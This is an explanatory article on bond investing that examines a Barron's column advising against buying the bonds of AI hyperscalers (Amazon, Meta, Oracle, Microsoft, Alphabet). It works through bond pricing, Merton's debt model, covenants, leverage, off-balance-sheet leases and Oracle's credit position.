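# Barron's case against owning the bonds of AI hyperscalers

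## What the column argued, and the bond terms it relies on

On 16 January 2026 Barron's, an American magazine for investors, published a column by Karishma Vanjani that advised readers not to buy the bonds of Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google. Vanjani calls them the five main "hyperscalers", meaning operators of very large data centres. All five were spending heavily on new centres to train and run artificial intelligence. Vanjani advised anyone who wanted a stake in AI to buy shares instead, because shareholders' potential gains have no limit if the buildout pays off, while bondholders earn a fixed return and can still lose money if it goes wrong. The column did not predict that the spending would fail.

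Mint, an Indian business newspaper, republished the column. Dow Jones, the publisher of Barron's, ran it on its newswire as Vanjani's *AI Bonds Could Devour The Credit Markets*. Telecomlive.in published an excerpt under a longer headline, *AI bonds could devour credit markets. Let stock investors take the risk*. The column's argument depends on both the quantity of new bonds, which the short headline covers, and the question of who should carry the risk, which the longer one adds.

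### Why cash-rich companies began to borrow

The five companies historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American firms did, and paid for investment with cash from their businesses, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which central banks own). Then capital expenditure, which is spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment, outgrew that cash. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, shrank at some of the companies. They could sell new shares, but AI share prices were volatile and each new share dilutes the existing owners. A bond lets a company spread the cost of a data centre over the years it uses the building.

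By Vanjani's count, the five sold over $120 billion of high-grade bonds in 2025, about seven times the total for the year before. Tracy's *AI hyperscalers will drive higher US corporate bond supply in 2026* (2026) gives a Bank of America count of $121 billion for 2025, a little over four times the 2020 to 2024 average of $28 billion a year. The multiples differ largely because of the comparison year, since Vanjani's ratio implies sales of only about $17 billion in 2024. Two-thirds of the 2025 total came from four deals that autumn, none of them Microsoft's. Oracle sold $18 billion in September, Meta sold $30 billion in October, and Alphabet and Amazon sold $17.5 billion and $15 billion in November. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that most of the 2025 bonds had maturities of more than five years.

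The borrowing has since sped up. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would pass $305 billion that year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026).

### What a bond promises, and how it can lose value

*What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide for small investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 4%. The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of face value, so the company pays $40 a year, normally as $20 every six months, and returns the $1,000 at the end. Over ten years the holder collects $1,400, and gets no more than that if the company does well.

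Now suppose the same investor puts $1,000 into the company's shares. The company doesn't promise to repay the money or to pay dividends, but the shareholder owns part of the business, so if the share price triples, the stake is worth $3,000. Bondholders are better protected in a bankruptcy because their claim on the company's assets comes ahead of the shareholders' claim. They may recover part of their money even if the shares end up worthless.

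Investors rarely talk about a bond's price without its yield. The yield to maturity is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price, holds to the end and receives every payment. At a price of $1,000 the example bond yields 4%. At $900 it yields 5.31%, because the buyer gets the same $40 a year for a smaller outlay and also gains $100 when the company repays the full face value. Written out for this bond, with *P* the price and *y* the yearly yield as a decimal:

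$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{20}\frac{20}{(1+y/2)^t}+\frac{1000}{(1+y/2)^{20}}$$

The payments in the numerators are fixed, so only the yield, *y*, can change. Because *y* is in the denominators, a higher yield means a lower price.

If similar companies start to offer new ten-year bonds at 5%, nobody will pay $1,000 for a bond that pays $40 a year, because the same money buys $50 a year elsewhere. An owner who wants to sell has to cut the price until the old bond also yields 5%, which by the formula means a price of about $922.

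Duration measures this sensitivity. It is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. In FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% for each such rise. The example bond has a duration of about 8. Longer bonds generally have higher durations, and several hyperscalers have borrowed for thirty years or more.

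A bond can lose value without anyone missing a payment. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on interest rates gives the example of a US Treasury bond, which is about as safe from default as a bond can be. With a 3% coupon and nine years left, the bond drops from $1,000 to $925 if market rates rise from 3% to 4%. A holder who waits until maturity still gets the full $1,000. A holder who has to sell early, or a fund that values its bonds at market prices, has a mark-to-market loss, meaning a fall in market price without a default.

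A company's bond can also lose value when its credit spread widens. The spread is the extra yield, above the Treasury yield, that investors demand for lending to a company instead of the government. When Vanjani wrote, ten-year Treasuries yielded 4.17% and Meta's ten-year bonds 4.92%, a spread of 0.75 percentage points, or 75 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If investors grow warier, or have too many Meta bonds on offer, the spread widens and the price falls even if Treasury yields don't move. Vanjani reports that spreads on hyperscaler bonds had jumped by as much as 0.6 points since mid-September 2025, while those on high-grade bonds in general had risen by less than 0.05. A 0.6-point rise lowers the price of the $1,000 example bond to about $952, and the $48 loss is more than a year's interest.

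Rating agencies grade companies on how likely they are to pay their debts. Investment grade, which Vanjani calls "high-grade", means a rating of at least BBB- on S&P's scale or Baa3 on Moody's. Bonds rated lower are called speculative-grade, high-yield or junk. *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (Gerut, 2026) gives the March 2026 ratings as Aa2 for Alphabet and Aa3 for Meta, both near the top of the scale, and Baa2 for Oracle, two steps above junk.

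The leverage ratio is a company's gross debt divided by one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). In the column, the ratios range from 0.22 for Microsoft to 4.1 for Oracle. A ratio of 0.22 means that less than three months of EBITDA would cover the whole debt.

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a price of one percentage point, cover on $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. Traders read a rising price as a sign of rising fear, though it is an imperfect gauge. Tracy reports that the price of five-year cover on Oracle more than tripled after its September bond sale, while investors were increasingly buying swaps to hedge their AI exposure. The BIS attributes the rise in swap prices across hyperscalers partly to the large supply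 of bonds and partly to doubt about whether the projects will be profitable.

### The argument, premise by premise

Vanjani wrote a magazine column and did not number the steps. They come out as six, and the support for them is uneven.

1. Shareholders have open-ended gains and bondholders do not. Vanjani explains this more than argues for it, and it needs little argument, since it follows from what each contract promises. The wording is a bit hard on bonds. It warns of a "total wipeout" in a default and leaves out that the shareholders would be behind the bondholders in the queue.

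2. Default is unlikely, but safety is what bond buyers want. Vanjani argues for the first half with the leverage ratios, which are low for every company except Oracle. The second half rests on a general remark about fixed-income investors and on one fund manager, Ryan Jungk of Newfleet Asset Management: "We expect to get our money back." Jungk does not want extra risk and extra reward from the highest-quality borrowers.

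3. The extra yield does not make up for the added risk. This is an assertion. Vanjani grants that the wider spreads make the bonds more appealing than they were in September, then answers that the risks are far greater. The evidence offered is that Oracle's default gauge reached a 16-year high and that Oracle disclosed another $248 billion of lease commitments. Both facts concern the weakest of the five. Vanjani also lists ten-year yields, from 4.22% for Microsoft to 5.78% for Oracle, but uses them to explain why some managers buy. Nowhere is there an estimate of how much yield would be enough.

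4. The main danger is the volume of new bonds. Vanjani argues for this one at most length. Bank of America strategists think the sector could borrow as much as $950 billion over three years. Nate Liddle, an analyst at the fund manager Columbia Threadneedle, worked out what would happen if the four companies other than Oracle borrowed until each had a leverage ratio of 1 by 2030. They would add $852 billion of debt, and the technology sector (with Amazon and Meta counted in it) would go from 10.5% of the investment-grade market to about 22%, close to the banks' 23%. Liddle thinks the companies can carry that much debt and the market cannot absorb it. The column does not spell out how the bondholder gets hurt, but the bond arithmetic fills the gap: to place so many bonds the companies must offer higher yields, and the prices of their existing bonds drop to match.

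5. Sectors that grew fast in credit markets have ended badly. Vanjani argues by example, with oil and gas after 2014, telecoms in the early 2000s and homebuilders in the middle of that decade. Robert Cohen of the bond manager DoubleLine adds that a sector which goes from very small to very large can build up excessive risk. Three busts do not give a failure rate, because the column has no list of sectors that grew quickly and were fine. The energy example also comes from speculative-grade debt, as Vanjani notes.

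6. Better bonds exist, and people who are enthusiastic about AI should own shares. This is mostly assertion. The alternatives are mortgage-backed securities from Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which pass on the payments from pools of American home loans, and the bonds of banks. Only the banks come with a reason: Jungk cites their high capital and the prospect that they will issue less in 2026. For the shares Vanjani points to an average gain of 23% in 2025 and to optimistic forecasts from Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan. There is no comparison of what an investor might lose in each.

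The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. Someone could accept that bondholders have no upside, that a large supply of new bonds is coming and that earlier booms ended in defaults, and still buy at a wide enough spread. If most investors expect the new supply, prices should already reflect some of it.

The column also shifts from one kind of loss to another. Its first premise relies on the risk of default, in which the bondholder loses the principal. By the fourth, Vanjani has set default aside for most of these companies and is warning about a fall in market price. Investors can lose money this way without a default. Two days before the column appeared, bondholders sued Oracle, which had not defaulted. Tracy reports their claim that they lost money because the company failed to disclose how much more debt it would need to sell. But a pension fund that plans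 to hold a bond until it matures can wait out a price fall that would hurt a mutual fund facing withdrawals, so the warning matters less to the pension fund.

Vanjani also quotes people on the other side. Janet Rilling of Allspring Global Investments had recently bought ten- and thirty-year Meta bonds, and had bought five- and ten-year Oracle bonds in September. Rilling expects some of the AI money to be wasted but thinks a manager can pick the borrowers that will be fine, saying, "It's our job to select the winners." Ed Al-Hussainy, a colleague of Liddle's at Columbia Threadneedle, calls the added spread "so fantastic" for managers whose mandates require them to buy investment-grade bonds, though Al-Hussainy personally prefers mortgage securities. Two months later Anders Persson, who runs fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, told Gerut that investors' willingness to lend for thirty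 or forty years suggested they saw a balance of risk and reward. For Persson, the open question was the one in the third premise, whether the bonds' prices compensate buyers for all the risks.

The column's advice is stronger than that of the sceptical banks it cites. Its advice, in the line under the Dow Jones headline, is to "steer clear". Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan were all underweight technology bonds, meaning they favoured holding less than the sector's share of the benchmark index. An investor can follow the banks' recommendation and still own a lot of Alphabet debt.

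## Who gains and who loses when a borrower takes a large risk

Vanjani's first premise is that shareholders can gain without limit and bondholders cannot, but this doesn't establish how much the difference costs a bondholder. That depends mostly on how much the company owes compared with what the whole business is worth. If the company owes very little, the cost can be zero.

### What each side receives

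In a simple example, a company has a single bond that pays no coupons. When the bond falls due, the whole company is worth *V* and owes *D*. If *V* is more than *D*, the company repays the bondholders in full and the shareholders keep the rest. If *V* is less than *D*, the bondholders receive *V* and the shareholders get nothing.

$$\text{bondholders}=\min(V,\,D)\qquad\text{shareholders}=\max(V-D,\,0)$$

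The two amounts always add up to *V*.

Now suppose the company is worth 100 and has a safe plan that will keep it there. The managers instead take a gamble that is equally likely to leave the company worth 190 or 10. The average is still 100, but the split between shareholders and bondholders can change.

| | Shareholders | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt of 20** | | |
| Safe plan, company worth 100 | 80 | 20 |
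| Gamble succeeds, company worth 190 | 170 | 20 |
| Gamble fails, company worth 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average of the gamble | 85 | 15 |
| **Debt of 5** | | |
| Safe plan, company worth 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Gamble succeeds, company worth 190 | 185 | 5 |
| Gamble fails, company worth 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the gamble | 95 | 5 |

If the company owes 20, the gamble adds 5 to the average value of the shareholders' claim and takes 5 from the bondholders', so the company as a whole is worth no more than before. If it owes 5, even a failed gamble leaves enough to repay the bondholders, so no value passes from them to the shareholders.

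The failed gamble destroys 90% of the company, but lenders owed 10 or less would still lose nothing. For comparison, Gerut put Alphabet's total obligations in March 2026, including leases that had not yet started, at about 3.4% of its stock market value. Stock market value is an imperfect stand-in for *V* because it would shrink in the bust that lenders worry about, but 3.4% still leaves them a very thick cushion. Oracle's cushion is thinner, and the premise has more force there.

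### A loan with an insurance policy inside it

The economist Robert Merton worked out what the asymmetry should cost a lender in his 1974 paper *On the pricing of corporate debt*. The paper treats shares and bonds as options. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. The shareholders of an indebted company have the same kind of right, because they can pay *D* and keep the company, or walk away if it is worth less than *D*.

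A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, and it works like insurance against a fall in value. In Mitchell's interview with Merton, *Model Mind* (2004), Merton describes a risky bond as a safe loan minus a guarantee. Whoever buys the bond lends money and also insures the company's assets, which amounts to having sold a put option on them:

$$\min(V,\,D)=D-\max(D-V,\,0)$$

In the example with debt of 20, the insurance costs the bondholders 10 half the time, or 5 on average, which is the amount that moved to the shareholders.

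Options become more valuable when the thing underneath them becomes more volatile, because the holder collects the good outcomes and can ignore the bad ones. So if a company becomes riskier and nothing else changes, its shares gain value and its bonds lose it. Carr (2006), in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*, gives Merton's formula for the price of the bond today, *B*:

$$B=V\,N(-d_1)+De^{-rT}N(d_2)$$

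$$d_1=\frac{\ln(V/D)+(r+\sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *V* is the company's value today, *r* the safe interest rate, *T* the years until the debt is due and *σ* the yearly volatility of the company's value. *N*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Suppose a company is worth 100 and owes 20 in ten years, and the safe rate is 4%. If the volatility of the company's value is 25%, its bond should yield only about 4 basis points more than a safe one. If the volatility is 40%, the bond should yield about 74 basis points more. If the company owes only 5, the same increase in volatility raises the extra yield from practically zero to less than 7 basis points.

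These are not estimates for any hyperscaler. Carr notes that the original model assumed one debt and no coupons, and that it overvalued short-term corporate bonds. A large part of a real bond's price also reflects how hard the bond is to sell, which the formula leaves out. But the pattern still shows that a lender to a company with little debt can badly misjudge the risk and lose very little.

### When shareholders choose the projects

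Jensen and Meckling argue in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would want to try long shots, since the lenders would bear most of the cost of failure. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own at stake.

An owner in that position may even prefer a gamble that makes the company worth less. If the successful outcome in the example were 184 instead of 190, the company's average value would drop to 97, a loss of 3. With debt of 20, the shareholders would still average 82 instead of 80, because the bondholders would lose 5 on average. With debt of 5, the shareholders would bear the whole loss of 3.

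Most hyperscalers look much more like the company with debt of 5, so they probably aren't spending on AI to exploit their lenders.

The economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote in 1972 that this conflict was probably unimportant in practice. A project worth more than it costs raises the value of the shares and also makes the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling quoted them and replied that the conflict's importance was an empirical question, and that some projects help shareholders while reducing the company's total value. Both points apply to data centres. If they earn more than they cost, bondholders end up with a stronger borrower, although the price of a bond that was already very safe has little room to rise.

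The timing of lenders' discovery matters most to someone deciding whether to buy today. Buyers who see the gamble coming will pay only 15 for a promise of 20. They lose nothing on average, and the company bears the cost because it raises less money. Lenders who paid 20 while the company still had its safe plan are the ones who get hurt. An investor who bought a forty-year Meta bond in 2023, before the borrowing surge, may have this complaint, but someone who buys one in December 2026 knows about the data centres and can ask for a price that allows for them.

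### Later lenders with an equal claim

Bondholders can also lose through dilution, even if the company's projects are no riskier than before. If the company borrows more and then fails, the new lenders share equally with the old ones in whatever is left.

In the failed gamble, the company is worth 10 and owes 20, so the bondholders recover half of what they are owed. If the company had borrowed another 20 of equal rank and handed the money to its shareholders, lenders with claims of 40 would share the 10, and the old bondholders would recover only a quarter.

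But suppose the company had spent the extra 20 on data centres that kept their full value. The lenders would have 30 to share, and the old bondholders would recover three-quarters of what they were owed, more than if the company had never borrowed again. They would break even if the data centres kept half their value. So whether new debt harms old lenders depends on how much the purchases would sell for if the company failed. Land and power connections might hold their value better than chips that are several years old.

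Alphabet's borrowing in 2026 shows how quickly a company can add debt that ranks equally with its existing bonds. In February it sold £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion of bonds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). Alphabet's filing of 11 May 2026 reports another €9 billion and C$9.5 billion, and its filing of 21 May 2026 adds ¥576.9 billion. In June, however, Alphabet (2026) offered preferred stock that must later convert into shares. Preferred stock ranks below the bonds, so money raised that way adds to the capital that absorbs losses before bondholders do.

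### What the bond contracts restrict

Lenders can try to protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in the bond contract about what the company will or won't do. High-yield bonds often limit further borrowing and dividends. Investment-grade bonds usually have far fewer restrictions. Their common covenants limit how much property the company can pledge to other lenders or sell and lease back, and require any company that absorbs the borrower to take on its bonds. Many investment-grade bonds also let holders sell them back to the company at slightly above face value if a takeover comes with a downgrade to junk.

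Alphabet's bonds have less protection than that. According to the *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the February sterling bonds, Alphabet does not have to maintain any financial ratio, or buy the bonds back if someone takes control of the company. It can issue unlimited new debt of equal rank, as well as secured or senior debt that would be repaid ahead of these bonds. It can also sell buildings and lease them back, pay dividends, buy back shares and enter into "highly leveraged transactions".

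Alphabet's *Form S-3 Registration Statement* (2025) sets out what the contract does require. Alphabet must pay on time, with 30 days' grace for interest. If it merges into another company, the successor must be an American corporation that takes on the debt. If it breaks a promise and doesn't fix the breach within 90 days of written notice, the holders of a quarter of a bond series can demand immediate repayment. Alphabet also can't reduce the interest or postpone the repayment date without the consent of every holder affected. Spending on AI, however large, would not in itself breach these terms.

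Meta's lenders accepted similar freedom. Meta's *Description of Notes* (2023) places no limit on further debt, including debt that ranks ahead of the bonds.

The Alphabet prospectus also discloses that the bonds are debts of the parent company alone, while its subsidiaries, chiefly Google, run most of the business. If Google failed, its own creditors would have a claim on its assets before Alphabet's bondholders did. At the end of 2025 the subsidiaries had no long-term debt and only about $2.5 billion of finance leases. But the group had also signed leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun and would require $58.5 billion in future payments. Some of those obligations could rank ahead of the bonds.

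Merton's simple case assumes that the company cannot issue new debt of equal or higher rank, pay dividends or buy back shares before the bond matures. Alphabet's contract permits all of these, so the formula somewhat overstates the value of its bonds.

Professional investors might accept so little protection because, as Jensen and Meckling argue, complete protection is impractical. The covenants would have to cover so much of what the company does that bondholders would nearly be managing it, and they would sometimes block good projects. Lenders can pay less for the bonds instead. When the debt is very small relative to the company, the risk a covenant guards against is remote, so a lender gives up little by going without one. But nothing in Alphabet's contract keeps the debt that small, and one series of the sterling bonds matures after 2100.

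### Losses without a default

Risky projects and dilution can reduce what the company eventually repays, but a bondholder can have a mark-to-market loss even if it repays everyone.

For example, the forty-year bonds Meta issued in November 2025 carry a coupon of 5.75%, while those it issued in May 2026 carry 6.45%, according to filings listed by BamSEC (2026), a database of company documents. Once buyers can get 6.45%, the older bond should be worth only about $900 for each $1,000 of face value, a fall of roughly 10% in six months, even though Meta had not defaulted. Part of the rise in the coupon may have come from Treasury yields, so it would be wrong to blame the whole loss on AI.

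Much larger falls have happened to companies that seemed safe. Merton told Mitchell that some bonds of Xerox, the copier maker, fell from 100 cents on the dollar to 33 for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Its shareholders did no better than its bondholders. By Carr's figures, the shares fell 84%, from $29.75 in March 2000 to $4.63 at the end of that year, though the company later recovered.

### Two other versions of the argument

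Neil Unmack made the same case seven weeks before Vanjani, in Reuters Breakingviews' *Bond investors hitch one-way ride on AI big dipper* (26 November 2025). He argued that the best bondholders can hope for is that debt stays level or falls.

Unmack also quantifies the downside, which Vanjani does not. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that disappointing AI revenue could push the average investment-grade spread from 0.85 percentage points to about 2. A rise of that size would lower the price of a $1,000 ten-year bond with a 4% coupon to about $911, which would be a large one-year loss for a bond fund but far from a total one.

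Unmack is less pessimistic than the headline. The companies start with very little debt, and the rush to borrow could benefit bondholders if they can charge healthy, growing borrowers higher interest. But Unmack thought lenders weren't charging much at the time. Except for Oracle, the market-implied risk of default was close to or below its level two years earlier.

In *The AI debt boom does not augur well for investors* (2026), Michael Contopoulos states the asymmetry almost exactly as Vanjani does. Contopoulos is deputy chief investment officer at Richard Bernstein Advisors, an American investment firm. Like Vanjani, he worries more about falling bond prices than about default.

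Contopoulos adds that lenders could lose even if the technology does well. Someone who lends for forty years to pay for data centres is relying on the buildings to stay useful for decades. Faster progress in AI could make that less likely, if better chips need much less space and cooling or if computing moves back to local machines. The buildings would then stop being useful before the debt was repaid. This is a good reason to be wary of the longest bonds. It is a weaker reason to expect a default, because the companies repay their bonds from all their earnings, and search advertising would still bring in money if a data centre stood empty.

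Contopoulos does not share Vanjani's enthusiasm for the shares. According to the commentary, the borrowing is unlikely to be good for shareholders either, because high returns tend to come from places where capital is scarce. Someone can therefore take the asymmetry between shares and bonds seriously without thinking the shares are a good buy.

### What the asymmetry leaves out

Bondholders give up the upside in exchange for being repaid before shareholders. If the gamble fails with debt of 20, which is about the worst case for bondholders in the example, they lose half their money and shareholders lose all of theirs. With debt of 5, shareholders lose about 95% and bondholders lose nothing. Vanjani's advice to take AI risk through shares can still be sensible for someone who wants that risk, but shareholders take losses first.

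"Unlimited" also describes what can happen without indicating how likely it is. In the example, the gain of 5 goes to people who owned the shares before the managers switched plans. If both markets price the gamble correctly, anyone who buys afterwards pays 85 for shares worth 85 on average, or 15 for bonds worth 15 on average, so neither buyer has an advantage. The premise favours shares for a new buyer only if bonds are overpriced given the risk, or shares are underpriced given the potential success.

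The shares may not have been cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues warned in January 2026 that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations, and that share prices had come to reflect far more optimism than debt prices did. That gap could mean that bond investors were too cautious or that shareholders were too hopeful.

A long horizon doesn't remove the risk. Merton and Mitchell discussed the popular claim that shares are almost certain to beat bonds if one waits long enough. If that were true, insurance against shares falling behind would be cheap. Merton guessed that insuring $100 of American shares against doing worse than a long-term bond over forty years would cost $45 to $50. That estimate is for the whole market, and a handful of companies making the same bet should be harder to insure.

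An investor doesn't have to choose between shares and bonds. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that companies sell bonds to pessimists and shares to optimists, which is close to Vanjani's advice. Jensen and Meckling answer that investors can undo this division by buying the same fraction of each. Someone with a tenth of the shares and a tenth of the bonds in the example has a stake worth 10 under the safe plan and 10 on average under the gamble, because any value the bonds lose to the shares stays in the same portfolio.

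## Could these companies fail to repay?

A company defaults when a payment comes due and it can't get the cash from its business, new lenders or a share sale. Vanjani calls default unlikely for all five hyperscalers. In December 2026 that is still a fair judgement of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Oracle has had a much worse year, and its bondholders now have reason to think about default as well as falling bond prices.

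### Debt compared with earnings

The column relies on leverage ratios. Gross debt was 0.22 times yearly EBITDA at Microsoft, 0.49 at Alphabet, 0.56 at Amazon, 0.57 at Meta and 4.1 at Oracle. Vanjani says Microsoft could in theory repay all its debt in under three months, but to do so it would have to pay no tax or interest and stop buying chips. Oracle would need more than four years on the same terms.

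The ability to pay interest is a more practical test, because large companies usually replace maturing bonds with new ones and only have to keep paying the interest. Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem for the Stock Market* (2026) put the average yield on hyperscaler bonds maturing in 2035 at 5.7% in August. A company that owes 0.57 times its EBITDA and pays 5.7% on all of it spends about 3% of EBITDA on interest. Its EBITDA could fall by 90% and still cover the interest three times.

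Oracle has far less room to absorb interest costs. The fixed-rate notes it sold in November carry coupons from 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). If Oracle paid 7% on all its debt, interest would take about 29% of EBITDA. It pays less than that today because its older bonds have lower coupons, but the share will rise as those bonds mature.

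Investment-grade companies rarely default. Dow Jones reports that less than 1% of that market has defaulted in 26 years, which is under 0.04% a year. That figure probably makes the bonds look a little safer than they are. A failing company usually loses its investment-grade rating first and defaults later as a junk borrower, and someone who bought its bonds before the downgrade still takes the loss.

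The leverage ratios are almost a year old, and the companies have borrowed heavily since. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gives newer totals for the group. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at Invesco, a fund manager that may hold these companies' bonds. By Brill's figures, hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. Brill describes the debt as "nearly matched" by the earnings, but the ratio of the two increases is

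$$\frac{365}{323}\approx1.13$$

So each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA came with $1.13 of extra debt. In January, every company except Oracle had a ratio of debt to EBITDA below 0.6. Borrowing on these terms raises the group's combined ratio towards 1.13 but can't push it above that.

The total also combines companies that borrowed different amounts. Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026, according to Brill, so if its earnings growth is included in the $323 billion, the others added more than $1.13 of debt per dollar of EBITDA. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds that year and Alphabet about $80 billion, including bonds in foreign currencies, so their ratios of debt to EBITDA have probably risen the most.

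A ratio of 1.1 would still be low. *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026), an article from the IESE business school, calculates a median ratio of 2.85 for listed American companies in the industries that AI is likely to affect most, and about 3.9 for those in other industries. Four of the hyperscalers could double their debt without any growth in earnings and stay well below those levels. Oracle is already slightly above them.

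### What EBITDA leaves out

EBITDA is a generous measure for a company that buys a lot of chips. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for chips that last five years and earn $18 million a year after power and staff costs. Its EBITDA goes up by $18 million a year. But over five years the chips earn only $90 million, $10 million less than they cost, before any interest.

Ordinary profit would show the loss, because accountants would spread the $100 million over five years and subtract $20 million of depreciation from each year's $18 million. EBITDA excludes both depreciation and the original purchase, which counts as capital expenditure. The company can therefore report higher EBITDA every year on chips that lose money. The distortion would be much smaller for a pipeline that lasts fifty years.

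Free cash flow includes the purchase as soon as the company pays for it. Eufinger and Sakasai report that in mid-May 2026, analysts expected the five companies to spend over $690 billion on capital expenditure that year, almost as much as the cash from their operations. The companies differ a great deal. The table lists these forecasts for each company, along with the January ratios and credit ratings. Most of the ratings come from *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Meta's is the Moody's rating from March.

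| | Debt divided by EBITDA, January 2026 | Rating in 2026 | Expected capital expenditure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.22 | AAA | Well below operating cash flow |
| Alphabet | 0.49 | AA+ | Slightly below |
| Amazon | 0.56 | AA | Above |
| Meta | 0.57 | Aa3 (equivalent to AA-) | Slightly below |
| Oracle | 4.1 | BBB- | About twice operating cash flow |

The companies' cash position has tightened since May. Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. Brill expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. That recovery depends partly on a forecast that EBITDA will more than double from 2026 to 2029, growing by 30% a year, and EBITDA will fall short of that forecast if AI disappoints.

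Free cash flow can also make these companies look weaker than they are, because most of their capital spending is optional. The five companies' operations bring in about as much cash as the roughly $690 billion they spend on capital projects. If they halved that spending, they would have about $345 billion a year to spare, nearly as much as all the debt they have added since the end of 2024.

The calculation is too optimistic. Some of the operating cash comes from AI customers and would shrink in a bust, and the companies have already signed contracts for part of the future spending.

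### Leases and debts in other companies' names

A company that leases a data centre can commit to decades of payments without borrowing. American accounting rules put the lease on the balance sheet when the tenant can use the building. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. PIMCO (2026), a large American bond manager, added up the hyperscalers' commitments of this kind and got $822 billion, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

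Vanjani says that including lease commitments barely changes the leverage ratios, except at Amazon, where the ratio rises above 1. This presumably counts only leases that have begun, which would exclude Oracle's additional $248 billion in lease commitments.

Another way to keep debt off the balance sheet is to have someone else borrow. The borrower is usually a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own a single project and raise money against it. Its lenders have a claim on the project and its contracts, but normally not on anything else the sponsor owns. Eufinger and Sakasai put the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion, including $27 billion for Hyperion, the data centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana.

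Meta announced the Hyperion deal in October 2025. Funds run by Blue Owl, an American investment firm, own 80% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta owns the other 20%. The borrower is not Meta but a vehicle on Blue Owl's side, which sold the bonds, with PIMCO as a major buyer. Meta will rent the whole campus from the venture, and the rent will go towards paying the bondholders.

Meta's leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend, while the bonds run for more than twenty. To make up for this, Meta guaranteed the venture a minimum value for the campus over the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves in that time and the campus is worth less than the minimum, Meta may have to pay the difference, up to a limit.

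Meta has therefore sold the venture something like a put option on the data centre. The payment would be largest after demand for computing collapsed, when Meta would have the most reason to leave and the venture would struggle to find another tenant. Meta would then have to make this payment in a bad year, while still owing its ordinary bondholders.

Meta does not count the venture's debt as its own because it doesn't control the venture. When the campus opens, Meta will record a liability for the rent, but only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay. It will include the guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. Meta's EBITDA was roughly $100 billion in 2025, so counting the full $27 billion as Meta's debt raises its leverage ratio from 0.57 to about 0.84, a large increase but still a low ratio.

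In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much higher estimate, that the major hyperscalers might have $1.65 trillion of "hidden debts". Axios describes these as obligations kept off the balance sheet, often leases that have not begun. PIMCO's $822 billion would account for about half, if the two counts cover the same companies. The rest may well be orders for chips and electricity, and guarantees like Meta's.

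It is misleading to count all of this as debt. The total adds up payments due over many years as if they were all due today. If the $822 billion of rent were due in equal yearly amounts over fifteen years, it would be worth about $530 billion now at an interest rate of 6%. The companies also get something in return for each payment. An order for next year's chips is already part of next year's capital expenditure, so adding the $1.65 trillion to the expected cash shortfall counts some of the money twice.

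PIMCO found the leases in ordinary quarterly filings, so the obligations aren't really hidden. But they make it harder for the companies to avoid default by cutting spending. A hyperscaler can drop a data centre it has only planned, but it has to pay for one it has signed a lease on, even if it has no use for the building.

### Oracle's worse position

Oracle's capital expenditure has exceeded its income by a growing amount. Its free cash flow was minus $24 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*), and minus $35 billion in the twelve months to the end of August, according to the rating agency Moody's. S&P thinks it could reach minus $42 billion in fiscal 2027.

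After talking to Oracle, S&P raised its forecast of the company's 2027 capital expenditure on buildings and equipment from $60 billion to $95 billion. That is more than the $90 billion of total revenue that Oracle (2026) told investors in March to expect for fiscal 2027.

Oracle's lease commitments come on top of its bonds. It owed a little over $100 billion when the column appeared, so a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.1 implies EBITDA of about $26 billion. If the $248 billion of leases also ran for fifteen years, their present value at a 6% discount rate would be about $160 billion, or another six times EBITDA. This comparison is harsh, because the leased data centres should bring in revenue that Oracle doesn't have yet. Moody's thinks the whole project, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion.

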